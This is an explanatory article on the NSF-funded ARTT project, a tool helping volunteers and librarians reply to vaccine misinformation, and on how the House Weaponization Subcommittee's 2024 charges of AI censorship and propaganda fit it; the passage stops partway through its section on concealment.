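# The ARTT project (Analysis and Response Toolkit for Trust) and the House Weaponization Subcommittee's report on the National Science Foundation

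## What was ARTT, and who paid for it?

The Analysis and Response Toolkit for Trust (ARTT) was an American research project that built software to help people reply to doubtful claims online, starting with the subject of vaccines. Hacks/Hackers, a journalism and technology nonprofit, led it with computer scientists at the University of Washington in Seattle. The money came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that supports much of the basic research at American universities. In February 2024, staff of the House Judiciary Committee and its Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government published a report on NSF, calling the programme that funded ARTT a source of AI-powered censorship and propaganda tools. How well that description fits ARTT depends first on what the team proposed to build and for whom.

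### The problem and the people

When a false claim about a vaccine circulates on social media, the platform can remove the post, label it or show it to fewer people. Much of the public argument about misinformation concerns these decisions, known as content moderation. ARTT's team started instead from the observation that people often learned a post was untrustworthy from the comments under it or from other members of their community, rather than from a platform's "fake news" label. Franziska Roesner, one of the project's leaders, described this finding from earlier research to the Allen School, the university's school of computer science.

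If that is right, the people who write the comments matter a good deal. They are often volunteers, librarians, health communicators or moderators of online groups, who, as the Allen School noted, have few resources and little expert guidance. A librarian may be sure that a claim about vaccines is wrong and still not know whether a public correction will persuade anyone or just start a quarrel. Hacks/Hackers (2022) described the problem as "What do I say (and how do I say it)?"

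NSF described the plan in the project's 2021 award sheet, a one-page public summary. The team would turn expert judgement about what makes information credible into datasets and taxonomies that a lay person could follow. It would also catalogue ways of responding that build trust, including correction. The software would draw on both so that a user could analyse a post and choose a reply. Besides correction, Hacks/Hackers named listening, empathising, de-escalating and several other possible responses. In this design the user replies to the post, and the software cannot remove it or limit its reach.

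The team started with vaccines partly because of the scale of the problem. The Allen School noted that the World Health Organization had listed vaccine hesitancy, meaning reluctance or refusal to vaccinate when vaccines are available, among the top ten threats to global health. But the team always intended the method to work for other subjects too, and NSF's summaries of the project promised results that would apply beyond vaccines.

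The principal investigator, who answers to the funder for the research, was Connie Moon Sehat, researcher-at-large at Hacks/Hackers. *Connie Moon Sehat*, her professional profile on MediaWell, lists a doctorate in twentieth-century German history from Rice University and some twenty years of work on technology and democratic life, including directing the NewsFrames project at Global Voices, an international citizen-media organisation. Her two co-principal investigators were Roesner, who co-directs the Allen School's Security and Privacy Research Lab, and Amy X. Zhang, who directs the school's Social Futures Lab.

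Three more members of the Washington faculty took part as senior personnel. Kate Starbird taught human-centred design and directed the university's Center for an Informed Public, which studies misinformation. Tim Althoff taught computer science, and Tanu Mitra taught at the Information School. When the project started, the Allen School also listed Jevin West, a co-founder of the same centre, as part of the team. Hacks/Hackers did not name him among the senior personnel a year later, and by then he had his own project under the same NSF programme.

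Several outside organisations joined in the first year, including Wikimedia DC, which supports Wikipedia's volunteers around Washington, D.C.; the MuckRock Foundation, which helps people obtain government records; and the Social Science Research Council, a nonprofit that promotes social research. Members of the World Health Organization's Vaccine Safety Net, a network of websites on vaccine safety, gave advice. Hacks/Hackers announced that the second stage would bring in the Center for Humane Technology, Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, the Georgia Tech Research Institute and members of the National Public Health Information Coalition, a body for public health communicators.

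The Social Science Research Council had the most clearly defined task of these partners. Its MediaWell programme, which follows research on misinformation, agreed to collect scholars' findings for the research catalogue behind the software. According to MediaWell, the work began with a March 2023 workshop, where specialists in psychology, disaster communication and other fields discussed the relevant literature. They looked beyond which messages might appeal to which people and asked how public health workers could form lasting bonds with the communities they serve. MediaWell then invited other scholars to submit references.

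### The Convergence Accelerator and Track F

NSF funded ARTT through the Convergence Accelerator, a programme it launched in 2019 to move research into practical use faster than ordinary grants do. "Convergence" here means that people from several disciplines, and from outside universities, work together on one problem. Phase 1 of the programme is a planning year. Each team spends nine months of it turning an idea into a first prototype, while coaches train the team in skills such as interviewing likely users and pitching a product. The team then presents its work to a review panel. Only Phase 1 teams may compete for Phase 2, which gives the winners two years to develop the prototype and find a way to keep it going after NSF's support ends.

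Each year's teams work on topics, or tracks, that NSF picks after consulting researchers and others. The two tracks for 2021 were one on the ocean economy and Track F, "Trust and Authenticity in Communication Systems". In its call for proposals, NSF (2021) gave Track F the goal of increasing citizens' trust in public information by preventing, mitigating and adapting to threats to communication systems.

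Teams could pursue that goal with very different products, so a place in Track F is little evidence of what any one team was building. NSF invited machine-learning techniques that platforms could use to detect signs of misinformation, and services that would operate between a platform and its readers to assess the trustworthiness of sources. It also invited tools to help people interpret what they read, and teaching materials for children and adults. In the same document, NSF wrote that democratic societies must educate people to respect both accurate information and freedom of expression.

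Zhang worked on two Track F projects with very different aims. ARTT was intended for a person in a conversation, while a University of Michigan team's project, "Misinformation Judgments with Public Legitimacy", concerned content moderation. According to the Allen School, panels of ordinary citizens would rule on disputed cases, and their rulings would train a forecasting service that platforms could use and that could also audit their decisions. The University of Washington's *Three UW teams awarded NSF Convergence Accelerator grants for misinformation, ocean projects* (2021) describes the Michigan project's purpose as helping media platforms decide how to flag articles that contain misinformation.

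### How much money

In 2021 NSF announced $21 million for 28 Phase 1 teams, which comes to $750,000 each. Sixteen worked on the ocean economy and twelve on Track F, so Track F's share of Phase 1 was $9 million. Six of the twelve went on to Phase 2 at $5 million each, or $30 million, which brings the track's total to $39 million.

ARTT's share has to be worked out from other sources, because neither of NSF's two award sheets for the project gives a dollar amount. They list a contract number, 49100421C0037, and a type, "R&D". For Phase 1, the Allen School reported $749,000 a team, slightly under the programme's round number. For Phase 2, Hacks/Hackers announced a new award of $5 million. That sum almost certainly excludes the first year's money, even though both phases ran under one contract number, because *H/H, partners awarded $5M in NSF Convergence Accelerator* calls it "additional". ARTT's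 total is therefore about $5.75 million, or roughly 15 per cent of the $39 million.

This figure is best read as a maximum. In its call for proposals, NSF offered "up to" $750,000 for Phase 1 and "up to" $5 million for Phase 2, with no more than $3 million of the Phase 2 money for the first year. NSF would initially fund only twelve months, and funding for the second year depended on a panel's review of the team's progress against agreed milestones.

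Another Track F project is an example of this practice. The University of Washington Information School's *‘Co-Designing for Trust’ team receives NSF Convergence Accelerator Phase 2 funding* (2022) announced a $5 million grant for community workshops in Texas and Washington state. According to HigherGov, a website that compiles data on federal awards, NSF at first obligated (legally committed) only $2,611,462, a little over half. Later amendments brought the total to $5 million. A "$5 million" headline in October 2022 therefore gave the amount a team could expect if all went well, much of which NSF had not yet committed.

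ARTT's payment schedule may have differed in detail from the workshop project's, because the two projects held different kinds of award. The workshop project held a cooperative agreement, a kind of grant in which the agency stays closely involved, and NSF wrote the rules above for grants and cooperative agreements. ARTT held a research and development contract. It probably won that contract through a parallel competition, which NSF ran under a Broad Agency Announcement to draw more proposals from organisations outside universities. Both competitions covered the same two-phase programme, however, and it would be surprising if NSF had promised one team all its money in advance while making the others pass a review.

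### A change of title and of user

On both award sheets, ARTT stands for "Analysis and Response for Trust Tool", where Hacks/Hackers used "Toolkit for Trust". The subtitle on the 2021 sheet ended in "Vaccine Hesitancy and Misinformation", which NSF shortened to "Vaccine Hesitancy" on the 2022 sheet for Phase 2.

The project's description shifted in the same direction. The 2021 summary opens with "minimizing misinformation must happen locally and on a smaller scale" and lists individuals and community moderators as the intended users of the software. The 2022 summary opens instead with "motivated citizens", meaning amateur volunteers, health communicators and local librarians who try to give their communities reliable information. It presents the software as a source of guidance and encouragement for them. The word "misinformation" appears three times in the first summary and once in the second,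 which describes the citizens' efforts as crucial to fighting it. The University of Washington also went from an unnamed participant to joint leader.

Neither NSF, on its award sheets, nor Hacks/Hackers, in its October 2022 announcement, gave a reason for the new wording. The core of the plan stayed the same: software to help a user analyse a post, research-based advice on replying, and vaccine safety as the first subject. The summary no longer mentioned moderators, but MediaWell still listed moderators of online communities among the intended users after the March 2023 workshop. This is somewhat relevant to the later dispute because a volunteer who moderates a discussion group can usually delete other people's posts. On both award sheets, the help ARTT offered was with analysing and answering posts.

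### The timetable

The contract dates from 15 September 2021. The Phase 2 sheet gives the same date and contract number, which suggests that NSF extended the existing contract instead of writing a new one. During the first year, the team built a prototype of the ARTT Guide, its web software. The team also appeared in the programme of NSF's 2022 Expo, where teams show their work to possible partners, under the title "The ARTT Of Building Conversational Trust".

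Hacks/Hackers announced the Phase 2 award on 24 October 2022. Roesner said the team was already organising groups of users to help finish the design: members of online communities, local health communicators, and educators who wanted to use the software to teach about social media. Under the schedule published with the announcement, partners would begin testing in May 2023. The team then planned to revise the software based on their comments, ask outsiders to look for cybersecurity problems, and release the ARTT Guide to the public in August 2024.

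That left fifteen months between the first partner tests and the release, and put the release near the end of the two years allowed for Phase 2. Under NSF's published rules, teams had to plan to finish within those two years, and NSF would grant extra time only in exceptional circumstances and without extra money.

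## How did the ARTT Guide work, and was it shown to help?

There appears to be no published evidence that people who used the ARTT Guide wrote better replies or had better conversations. The case for the Guide rests mostly on studies of the separate techniques it recommended. The team gathered these studies in the ARTT Catalog, the research database that MediaWell helped compile.

### Ten ways to reply

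Roesner and Zhang wrote in *The Analysis and Response Toolkit for Trust (ARTT)* that the Guide's main advantage was the variety of replies it offered, and that they did not intend it for winning arguments or shutting people down.

The team sorted these replies into ten response modes in four groups. The Understand group consists of listening, empathising and taking the other person's perspective. The Inform group consists of correcting, co-verifying (checking a claim together with the other person) and encouraging healthy inquiry (helping people ask good questions about what they read). The Connect group consists of sharing a personal story, inviting sociability by reminding people what they have in common, and de-escalating a quarrel. The fourth group has only one mode, not responding. Kimberly Tower summarised the Catalog's main findings on each mode in a review for the Social Science Research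 Council.

Research on correcting false claims is mixed. Tower concluded that almost anyone can correct misinformation effectively if readers regard that person as an expert or if the correction cites a source they trust. Tully and colleagues found in 2020 that a civil correction can also encourage other people to speak up. But Mosleh and colleagues found in 2021 that replying publicly with fact-checks led to more toxic language. Tower suggests a private message for such cases. That may make the other person less defensive, but it doesn't reach the other readers in the thread, who are often the reason for correcting a stranger.

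Empathising has more direct support when the topic is vaccines. Tower cites work by Gesser-Edelsburg and colleagues (2018) and by Gagneur (2020) in which addressing people's fears along with the misinformation was more effective than correcting the facts alone. Hangartner and colleagues (2021) tested replies to xenophobic posts. Replies that appealed to empathy led people to delete more of their old posts and write fewer new ones, even after four weeks, while warnings about consequences had no consistent effect. This is weaker evidence for ARTT's purpose, because people who post abuse about foreigners are not much like parents who fear a vaccine. Empathising can also exhaust the person who does it.

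Listening is harder online, because a silent listener looks the same as someone who has left. The Social Science Research Council's review therefore recommends restating what the other person wrote. In a study of posts by Wikipedia editors, Yeomans and colleagues (2020) found that explicit acknowledgements of understanding reduced personal attacks. But an early study of Portland's Restorative Listening Project found that relations between Black and white participants got worse when the white participants visibly struggled to listen. Taking someone's perspective carries a similar risk, since the user may guess wrong about what the other person thinks, so it works better after asking them.

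The evidence for co-verifying comes largely from classrooms. Students who learn with a teacher or classmates to open a new tab and investigate a source get better at spotting bias. A stranger in a comment thread doesn't have a teacher's authority or an hour of the other person's time. One of Tower's examples of healthy inquiry involves people more like ARTT's intended users. During the Covid-19 pandemic, local health departments in the American Midwest met with less conflict when they posted answers to common questions than when they rebutted false claims directly on Facebook.

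The Connect modes draw on research from even more distant settings. Goldstein and colleagues (2008) found that hotel guests were more likely to reuse their towels after reading that most guests did, and such reminders work best when they match the reader's surroundings. Munger (2020) found that appeals to Republican or Democratic values reduced partisan incivility on Twitter more than messages with no moral content. Personal stories tend to be more persuasive than statistics, and Shelby and Ernst (2013) argued for using the two together in vaccine communication.

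Finally, users have good reasons to say nothing, since trolls want attention and hostile exchanges can harm the person who keeps replying. Tower also recommends blocking and reporting users when they clearly break a platform's rules or when continuing the exchange would put someone in danger. This is the framework's only advice to users that relates to content moderation.

Few of these studies tested the Guide's intended use, helping one person answer another's doubts about vaccines in an online thread. The team acknowledged this gap in the software's manual, where it told users that tips do not work equally well everywhere and advised them to check where researchers had tested each one.

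### From comment to reply

Suppose a librarian sees this comment in a local parents' group: "My nephew stopped talking right after his MMR shot. Vaccines cause autism and doctors know it. Don't let them near your kids." (MMR is the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella.) The comment is imaginary, but the steps below follow *The ARTT Guide User Manual* from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, which gave it to people testing the software.

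The librarian logs in on a desktop computer, pastes the comment into a box and clicks "Analyze". The box also accepts a link to a news article, a Twitter post or a Reddit comment. If a user pastes text and a link together, the software analyses the text and offers to analyse the link separately.

The results appear as a set of cards that vary with the content. The fact-check card would probably be the most useful for this comment. The software searches Google's Fact Check Explorer for existing checks of the same claim, and fact-checkers have covered vaccines and autism many times. The card shows the claim, the person who made it, the fact-checker's rating and a link to the full article. Another card scores the comment's emotional tone from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). The comment's last sentence might also trigger a prototype card on potential harm, which flags explicit calls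 to action and content that targets children.

The software shows different cards for other kinds of material. For a news article, it shows ratings of the outlet's bias and factual record from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, and a journalistic quality score from the company Overtone. For a Twitter post, it estimates how likely the account is to be a bot. For a Wikipedia article, it reports the number of editors and any warnings they have attached.

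NSF's Phase 2 award sheet had compared the planned software to x-ray glasses, but the cards revealed less than that comparison suggested. A sentiment score measures tone, so a frightened parent's true story could score worse than a calm falsehood. According to the manual, even a reference page from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention might score poorly for journalistic quality. The manual recommends treating the results like those of a Google search, as several views of the content and not a verdict on it.

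Below the cards, the librarian finds a directory called "Community Resources on Vaccines", which lists websites that answer common questions. The team vetted each source for integrity (for example, whether it disclosed its funders), competence, and affinity with a particular community. A source had to meet at least half the criteria for competence and at least half for either integrity or affinity. The competence criteria included agreeing with the World Health Organization and promoting good immunisation practices.

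The directory therefore favoured vaccination by design, which is hard to reconcile with NSF's account of the project. NSF answered Senator Joni Ernst's criticism of the award in its *Response to Senator Ernst's December 2022 "Make 'em Squeal" Report* (2023), writing that ARTT did not embed the team's opinions or intend to persuade citizens. Users chose their own replies and could ignore every source and suggestion. But the team had picked sources that agreed with public health authorities, and in slides on its evaluation, the hospital described the purpose of the Guide's resources as building "vaccine confidence".

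To write the reply, the librarian clicks "Draft a Response", which opens a drafting area between two sidebars. The left sidebar lists tips, arranged by the goal of the conversation. If the librarian picks a tip on empathising, the right sidebar shows any sample responses (complete examples of a reply) and templates (starting points for the user's own) that go with it. The librarian can paste either into the drafting area with one click. An experimental feature also marks tips that might suit the post, with a blue dot for a strong match and a yellow dot for a tentative one.

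The librarian might end up with something like "I'm so sorry, that sounds frightening. I worried about the same thing before my daughter's shots. Could I send you what helped me decide?" This reply expresses empathy, shares a personal story and puts off the correction, which leaves the claim about autism unanswered for other parents in the group. The Guide does not post replies, so the librarian pastes the text into the group by hand.

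### How much of this was AI?

In August 2022, the host of a newscast by the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (ASTHO, 2022) introduced the Guide as an "AI project" and remarked that it seemed to do a lot of the user's thinking. Sehat did not mention AI in her answers. She described software that would analyse a post, list reliable local sources and offer nine ways to respond, with examples and templates to copy. She agreed when the host suggested that the Guide did not replace human judgement, saying that people in a conversation have an expertise that "no tool will ever have".

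The manual fits her description better than the host's, although the tested version did use machine learning for some scores. Researchers trained Botometer, the bot detector, on examples of human and automated accounts, and Wikipedia's article-quality ratings come from a similar system. VADER, the sentiment tool, is simpler. It looks up words in a list of emotionally charged terms and applies a set of rules. The manual gives little detail about Overtone's algorithm or how the software matched tips to posts. Sehat had also mentioned checks for viral spread and manipulative language, but neither was among the cards.

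Users of these programs chose from ready-made sample replies and templates, each labeled to show how far the team or outside experts had reviewed it. None of the programs wrote replies. In its 2023 response, NSF brought up language models as a danger. It wrote that hostile governments could use systems such as GPT-3 against Americans, and that research on trust could help people decide what to believe online.

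The evidence for a chatbot comes from *After Trump's Election, Several NSF-Funded Censorship Tools Go Missing* (2025), an article in The Federalist, a conservative online magazine. The article describes an online video in which Jim Chen of the University of Washington showed ARTT's "chatbot" responding differently as a Republican and as a Democrat, but it does not explain what the chatbot was for. The chatbot might have played a sceptical neighbour so that users could practise, or it might have drafted replies for different audiences, which would be a much bigger change to the Guide. The team may well have experimented with language models after the hospital's test, as many software projects did, but one sentence about a video does not establish that a chatbot ever became part of the Guide, or that the project was a chatbot from the start.

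### The Philadelphia evaluation

The Vaccine Education Center at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, a partner in the project, made the main attempt to find out whether the Guide helped. *Evaluation of The ARTT Tool Guide* (Shen, 2023) set out the plan in slides asking immunisation organisations to help recruit participants. The planned launch date was about 10 July 2023. Participants would complete a survey, use version 1.0 of the Guide for four weeks with text message reminders, and then complete a second survey. Small focus groups would follow. The hospital wanted people who worked in immunisation and public health, members of community organisations, and confident internet users such as Wikipedia editors. It offered them an incentive for each part they finished.

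Shen listed three things to assess: whether people used the Guide to create positive engagement on social media, whether the messages they produced were credible, and whether they found the software usable and valuable. The slides also note that the Guide depended on users recognising misinformation themselves. Someone who believed the comment about autism would have had no reason to paste it into the Guide.

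The study got at least as far as preparing for participants. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Analysis and Response Toolkit for Trust (ARTT) Guide*, a web page for participants, has a screening survey, a copy of the manual and information about payment by debit card. It gives no sample size or findings, and the hospital does not appear to have published results elsewhere.

Surveys and focus groups could have shown whether people found the Guide confusing, which features they used and whether they would recommend it. Even with results, they would have been much weaker evidence that the Guide caused an improvement, and Shen's plan does not mention a control group of similar people without the Guide. Suppose participants rated their confidence in answering vaccine claims at 5 out of 10 before the four weeks and 6 afterwards. People who received the same payments and text messages but no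 Guide might have gone from 5 to 5.8 because the study prompted them to have more of these conversations. The Guide would then have added only 0.2 points, but a before-and-after comparison would show a gain of a full point.

Dropouts make the problem worse, because people who disliked the software were probably the most likely to skip the second survey, which would raise the average among those who stayed. A user's confidence is also a poor measure of how a reply affects the person who receives it. To test that, the hospital could have given half the participants the Guide immediately and the other half a month later, then asked vaccine-hesitant readers to rate replies from both groups without knowing which group wrote them.

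### Evidence from related studies

The University of Washington team also studied the kind of people the Guide was for. *The Collaborative Practices and Motivations of Online Communities* (Yoon, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues, 2024), which Roesner and Zhang co-wrote, reports interviews with eight members of online communities for answering misinformation or coping with its effects. The university's recruitment page described the research as part of ARTT, although the paper acknowledges a separate NSF fellowship.

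Some of these volunteers had already built rough versions of what the Guide offered. Early contributors to Community Notes, the feature on X (formerly Twitter) that lets users add context to posts, shared lists of credible sources in a private chat group. One wrote reusable templates for recurring claims, but did not know whether anyone else used them. Members of another community met online every week to practise difficult conversations. One played a person with a strongly held belief, another asked questions, and the rest suggested better questions.

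These interviews support the team's view that volunteers need ready sources, reusable wording and encouragement. They also suggest that people get much of this help from each other, which fits the project's third aim of connecting users. But Yoon and colleagues did not test the Guide, and they warned that their sample of eight people, all from North America and Europe, was not representative. Their account of a Reddit community about vaccine misinformation came mainly from one member.

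Research on AI answers to vaccine questions offers indirect evidence about a tool that would write replies. *Can ChatGPT Counter Vaccine Hesitancy?*, published in 2025, tested GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, in October 2023 with fifteen common questions about whether vaccines work, their side effects and cultural objections to them. Two physicians independently compared the answers with guidelines from the federal government's vaccine advisers. They found the answers highly accurate and balanced, with encouragement to talk to a health professional. Newer models are far more capable, so getting the facts right is unlikely to be the main obstacle for such a tool now. The study did not test whether hesitant people found the answers convincing, or how the model would handle an angry comment instead of a clear question.

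AI can apparently help with tone as well. In one experiment described in *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (2024), American participants rated comments as more receptive to opposing views after a language model had rephrased them. Yeomans and colleagues linked receptiveness to fewer personal attacks among Wikipedia editors, so a language model might serve some of the same purpose as the Guide's templates. However, very few of the studies covered in the 2024 paper examined how users experience writing with such help, and writing in a divisive public thread, where careful replies often receive abuse, is harder than writing in an experiment.

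## What did the House report say, and do its charges fit ARTT?

The House committee's staff built their case against NSF on four projects other than ARTT. Their main charge, that NSF funded software to censor speech, fits the ARTT Guide poorly. Their charge that NSF funded propaganda comes closer. ARTT had drawn its fiercest criticism more than a year earlier, when a senator attacked it by name.

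### Senator Ernst's "naughty list"

On 1 December 2022, The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, published an investigation of NSF's award to Hacks/Hackers. Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, responded by giving President Joe Biden her "Squeal Award", a mock prize for what she considers wasteful spending. In her *December 2022 Squeal Award Letter* (Ernst, 2022), she urged NSF to redirect the money to students, teachers and researchers whose work she thought more deserving.

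She also accused the project of policing speech. The Fox News article *Former Google consultant confident Twitter censorship is happening on other platforms* quoted her claim that Hacks/Hackers had made a "naughty & nice list" of organisations and media. According to Fox, the project had marked The Daily Wire, the Daily Mail and the biologist Bret Weinstein as unreliable, and Vox, The Atlantic and The Guardian as reliable. Ernst warned that people who shared material from sources marked unreliable could expect trolling and censorship.

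The list does not seem to have been part of the ARTT software. The Daily Wire's *Senator blasts Biden for compiling naughty list of peddlers of misinformation* describes a separate project, for which Hacks/Hackers hired people to judge which outlets were credible on vaccines. According to the article, outlets that failed would be barred as sources on Wikipedia. Such a ban would be closer to censorship than anything in the Guide, because it would limit what volunteers could write in a widely read encyclopedia. But Wikipedia's editors decide which sources to allow, and an outside organisation can only advise them. They banned most citations of the Daily Mail in 2017, four years before ARTT began.

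Ernst's worry about ratings applies to the Guide in a milder form. The software showed users a third party's rating of a news outlet's bias and accuracy, and a user who relied on it might dismiss a true story because of where it appeared. That is a fair criticism of a research aid, though showing a librarian the rating doesn't stop anyone from sharing the article.

In its 2023 response to Ernst, the National Science Foundation identified ARTT by its contract number and called it an example of promising research that had passed merit review, in which experts assess competing proposals. Passing merit review is some evidence that specialists thought the project was sound, but it doesn't answer Ernst's objection that taxpayers should not be paying for this kind of project at all.

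### The committee's argument

House Republicans created the Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government in January 2023, soon after they won control of the chamber. Its chairman was Jim Jordan of Ohio, who also chaired the Judiciary Committee. The subcommittee's website gives its purpose as ensuring that the government "no longer works against the American People". Its budget was roughly $20 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Weaponization committee releases sprawling 17,000-page final report*. The final report came out in December 2024 and consists mostly of transcripts of the panel's 99 closed-door interviews and depositions.

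Two of the subcommittee's 2023 reports, one on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and one on universities, had accused federal officials of working with misinformation researchers to suppress Americans' speech. *The Weaponization of the National Science Foundation*, listed on the House Judiciary Committee's *Reports* page with a release date of 6 February 2024, extended the accusation to AI.

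The staff argued that people looking for objectionable posts can read only so many in a day, which limits how much speech they can suppress. They said AI removes that limit because it can check millions of posts. In their view, NSF was funding this kind of AI and so giving governments and technology companies the means to censor "at scale". They also accused NSF of hiding what it was doing, and concluded that Congress should cut off the money.

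The staff's point about manpower is sound, but it supports their case against NSF less than they needed. Large platforms were using machine learning to find and remove posts well before Track F began, and they had far more money and data for this than any university team. NSF could at most have improved a capacity the companies already had. The argument also applies only to software that finds posts so that somebody can suppress them, not to AI that helps a person search for a fact-check, which may be just as fast but removes nothing.

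### The four profiled projects

The staff profiled four Track F teams, which together received $13 million, a third of the track's total. Two of them, WiseDex and Search Lit, received about $750,000 each for Phase 1. Co-Insights and CourseCorrect each received the same amount for Phase 1 and another $5 million for Phase 2.

WiseDex, the University of Michigan project on judging misinformation in which Zhang also took part, was meant to help platforms enforce their rules against misinformation. Notes for the team's first pitch to NSF, which The Federalist quotes from the House report, described the service as helping companies by "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship".

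Meedan, the technology nonprofit behind Co-Insights, planned to use it to scan millions of posts for misinformation aimed at Asian-American and Pacific Islander communities. Meedan told The Federalist that its tools were opt-in and only provided additional information.

CourseCorrect, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was a dashboard to help journalists identify misinformation about vaccines and elections. The university later renamed it Chime In and said that it avoided content moderation, though it used social media advertising to show verified facts to selected networks of users.

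Search Lit, led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adapted teaching programmes to help people judge what they found online.

The WiseDex notes are the staff's best evidence, because the team was offering to help platforms decide which posts broke their rules and used the word "censorship" itself. But NSF turned WiseDex down for Phase 2, so the project most plainly designed for content moderation received less than 2 per cent of the track's $39 million.

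Search Lit is at the other extreme. It teaches people to check information, and if that counts as a censorship tool, so does much of what school librarians do. Including it shows how broadly the staff used the term, which matters for judging the charge against ARTT.

The day after the release, House Science Committee Democrats Zoe Lofgren, Valerie Foushee and Haley Stevens called the report a "baseless partisan attack" in *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2024). They compared it with earlier Republican attacks on climate scientists and noted that the Science Committee has exclusive jurisdiction over NSF. They also said that researchers, including students, had received death threats from online mobs, and that foreign governments were targeting Americans with disinformation.

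The threats are serious and a good reason to be careful about naming individual researchers in a political dispute. But the statement is a weak rebuttal, because the three members did not discuss the WiseDex pitch or any other document the staff had quoted. Foreign disinformation may justify research on the subject without justifying every tool a team proposes.

### How ARTT comes into it

The report's main text does not profile ARTT. Its charges apply to ARTT through claims about Track F as a whole, especially about funding. According to the Washington Times (2024), investigators found nearly $40 million in funding for AI tools that could censor information faster than humans. That sum includes up to $5.75 million for ARTT. It also includes money for Expert Voices Together, a support service for journalists and researchers, and for an Ohio State University project that the university described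 as disaster research to aid first responders.

Two people also connected ARTT to other projects. Zhang worked on both ARTT and WiseDex, which shows her interest in content moderation, but the two teams were building different things. The House report criticised Starbird, one of ARTT's senior personnel, for other work. She had advised CISA, and her centre had joined Stanford University in an election project that reported some posts to platforms. The staff used the phrase "inherently political" in connection with her. Their footnote cites an email to Starbird from Suzanne Spaulding, a former Homeland Security official, so it doesn't establish that Starbird wrote those words.

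None of this shows that ARTT was harmless, either. It means that the charges have to stand or fall on what the Guide did.

### Censorship

In the imaginary case of the comment about the MMR vaccine in a parents' group, a service like WiseDex would help the platform decide whether the comment broke its rules on vaccine misinformation. If the platform decided it did, it could delete the comment or show it to fewer people, and other parents might never see it. A librarian using the ARTT Guide could only write a reply, so the comment would stay up and its writer could respond.

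The Guide did not censor in the ordinary sense of the word, because it added replies to the conversation. Critics could still object that people may stop posting if enough strangers correct them, and Ernst's reference to trolling suggests a worry of this sort. Hangartner and colleagues' experiment with xenophobic posts offers some support for this objection, since the people who received empathetic replies deleted more of what they had written. But they deleted it themselves after reading an objection, and a definition of censorship that covers this would also cover most arguments that change someone's mind.

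A better objection is that the technology could be put to other uses. Software that flags potentially harmful posts for a librarian could in principle flag them for a platform, and NSF's 2021 summary had promised datasets of expert judgements about credibility, which a company might have found useful for training its own filters. The version that the Philadelphia hospital tested gives little reason for alarm, though. It took much of its analysis from existing services. The House staff worried that such technology would remove the limit set by human labour, but this version did little to remove it, because a person still had to find each post, judge it and write the answer.

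Moderation was a minor part of the project, which gave advice on reporting abusive users and had early plans to include community moderators. But users can report posts, and moderators can delete them, without ARTT.

NSF told The Federalist in 2025 that it "plays no role in content policies nor content regulations". This is easier to accept for ARTT than for WiseDex. NSF could not order a platform to remove anything, but it paid the WiseDex team to help platforms apply their content policies, which is a role of some kind. The news site Indicator published a broader defence after NSF cancelled many research awards in 2025. A former member of a platform's trust and safety team reviewed some of the awards and found none that appeared to involve working directly with a platform to remove content. This is useful evidence about the field, but it concerns the cancelled awards, not Track F's first-year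 projects.

A bill that one member of the subcommittee has since introduced also shows how ARTT differs from the charge. In June 2026, Rep. Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a bill to let citizens sue federal employees who use AI to violate their First Amendment rights, according to her office's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026). The natural plaintiff would be someone whose post a federal official had suppressed with the help of AI. It is hard to see what the writer of the MMR comment could sue over, because a librarian had replied to it and no official had restricted it.

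### Propaganda

The House staff's accusation covered promoting viewpoints as well as removing posts. Hageman's *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* quotes their description of tools that could shape public opinion by "restricting certain viewpoints or promoting others". The second part of that description fits ARTT, which promoted a viewpoint but did not restrict any.

The case against ARTT is that it hid the government's role in a way that ordinary public health advertising does not. When a health agency advertises a vaccine, people can see who paid for the advertisement and can discount it if they distrust the agency, but ARTT worked through people whom the audience already trusted. Fox News reported the project's view that friends and family are more successful at influencing people than fact-checks on social media. The Guide gave friends and family sentences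 they could paste into a reply and a directory of approved sources. A mother who received a kind message about vaccines from the local librarian would have no way of knowing that federally funded software had supplied some of the wording.

If the same software were developed under a government hostile to vaccines, the team would vet sources for agreement with different authorities, and the templates would help worried relatives talk parents out of vaccinating. Many of ARTT's supporters would call that propaganda, even if users were free to ignore every suggestion.

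The comparison is not entirely fair, because the evidence on vaccines and autism is overwhelmingly on one side, and a directory that gave both sides equal space would mislead its users. But competent authorities do disagree on some questions of vaccine policy. In 2023 the World Health Organization classed healthy children as a low priority for Covid-19 vaccination, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended vaccination for nearly everyone over six months old. ARTT's requirement that sources agree with the World Health Organization was a reasonable way to filter out false claims about autism, but it was much less reasonable for disputes like this one.

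Still, "propaganda" overstates what ARTT did. Its users came to the Guide because they already wanted to answer a claim, and they decided what to write. Some response modes, such as listening or not responding, promote no opinion about vaccines. American governments have long tried to persuade people to vaccinate, stop smoking and wear seat belts, and the First Amendment does not require them to be neutral on such matters. The project had also had little chance to influence anyone by the time the House report came out, because the Guide's planned public release was still six months away.

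A more accurate complaint would be that NSF funded help for one side of a public argument and then described that help as neutral in its answer to Ernst. The agency could have openly defended the aim as a public health measure.

NSF defended itself largely by explaining how it had chosen the projects. In a June 2023 letter, it said that it had settled on Track F's topic in 2020, that Congress had directed it towards such research, and that the projects had gone through merit review. Donald Trump was president in 2020, so the date is good evidence that the Biden administration did not invent Track F. But the date has no bearing on the individual awards, which NSF made in 2021 and 2022.

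The directions from Congress are a partial answer. NSF later told The Federalist that Congress had asked it, in spending bills and in the IOGAN Act, a 2020 law on research into computer-generated fakes, to address "safety, ethics and adversarial influence online". Research on trust and misinformation fits that request fairly well, but advice on what to tell a neighbour about vaccines fits it only loosely, and funding that advice was NSF's own choice.

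### Concealment

Finally, the staff charged that NSF had tried to hide its role. They pointed out that NSF issued no press release when Track F's teams entered Phase 2. They also cited a media strategy and officials' discussion of a list of news outlets to avoid, an idea NSF dropped.

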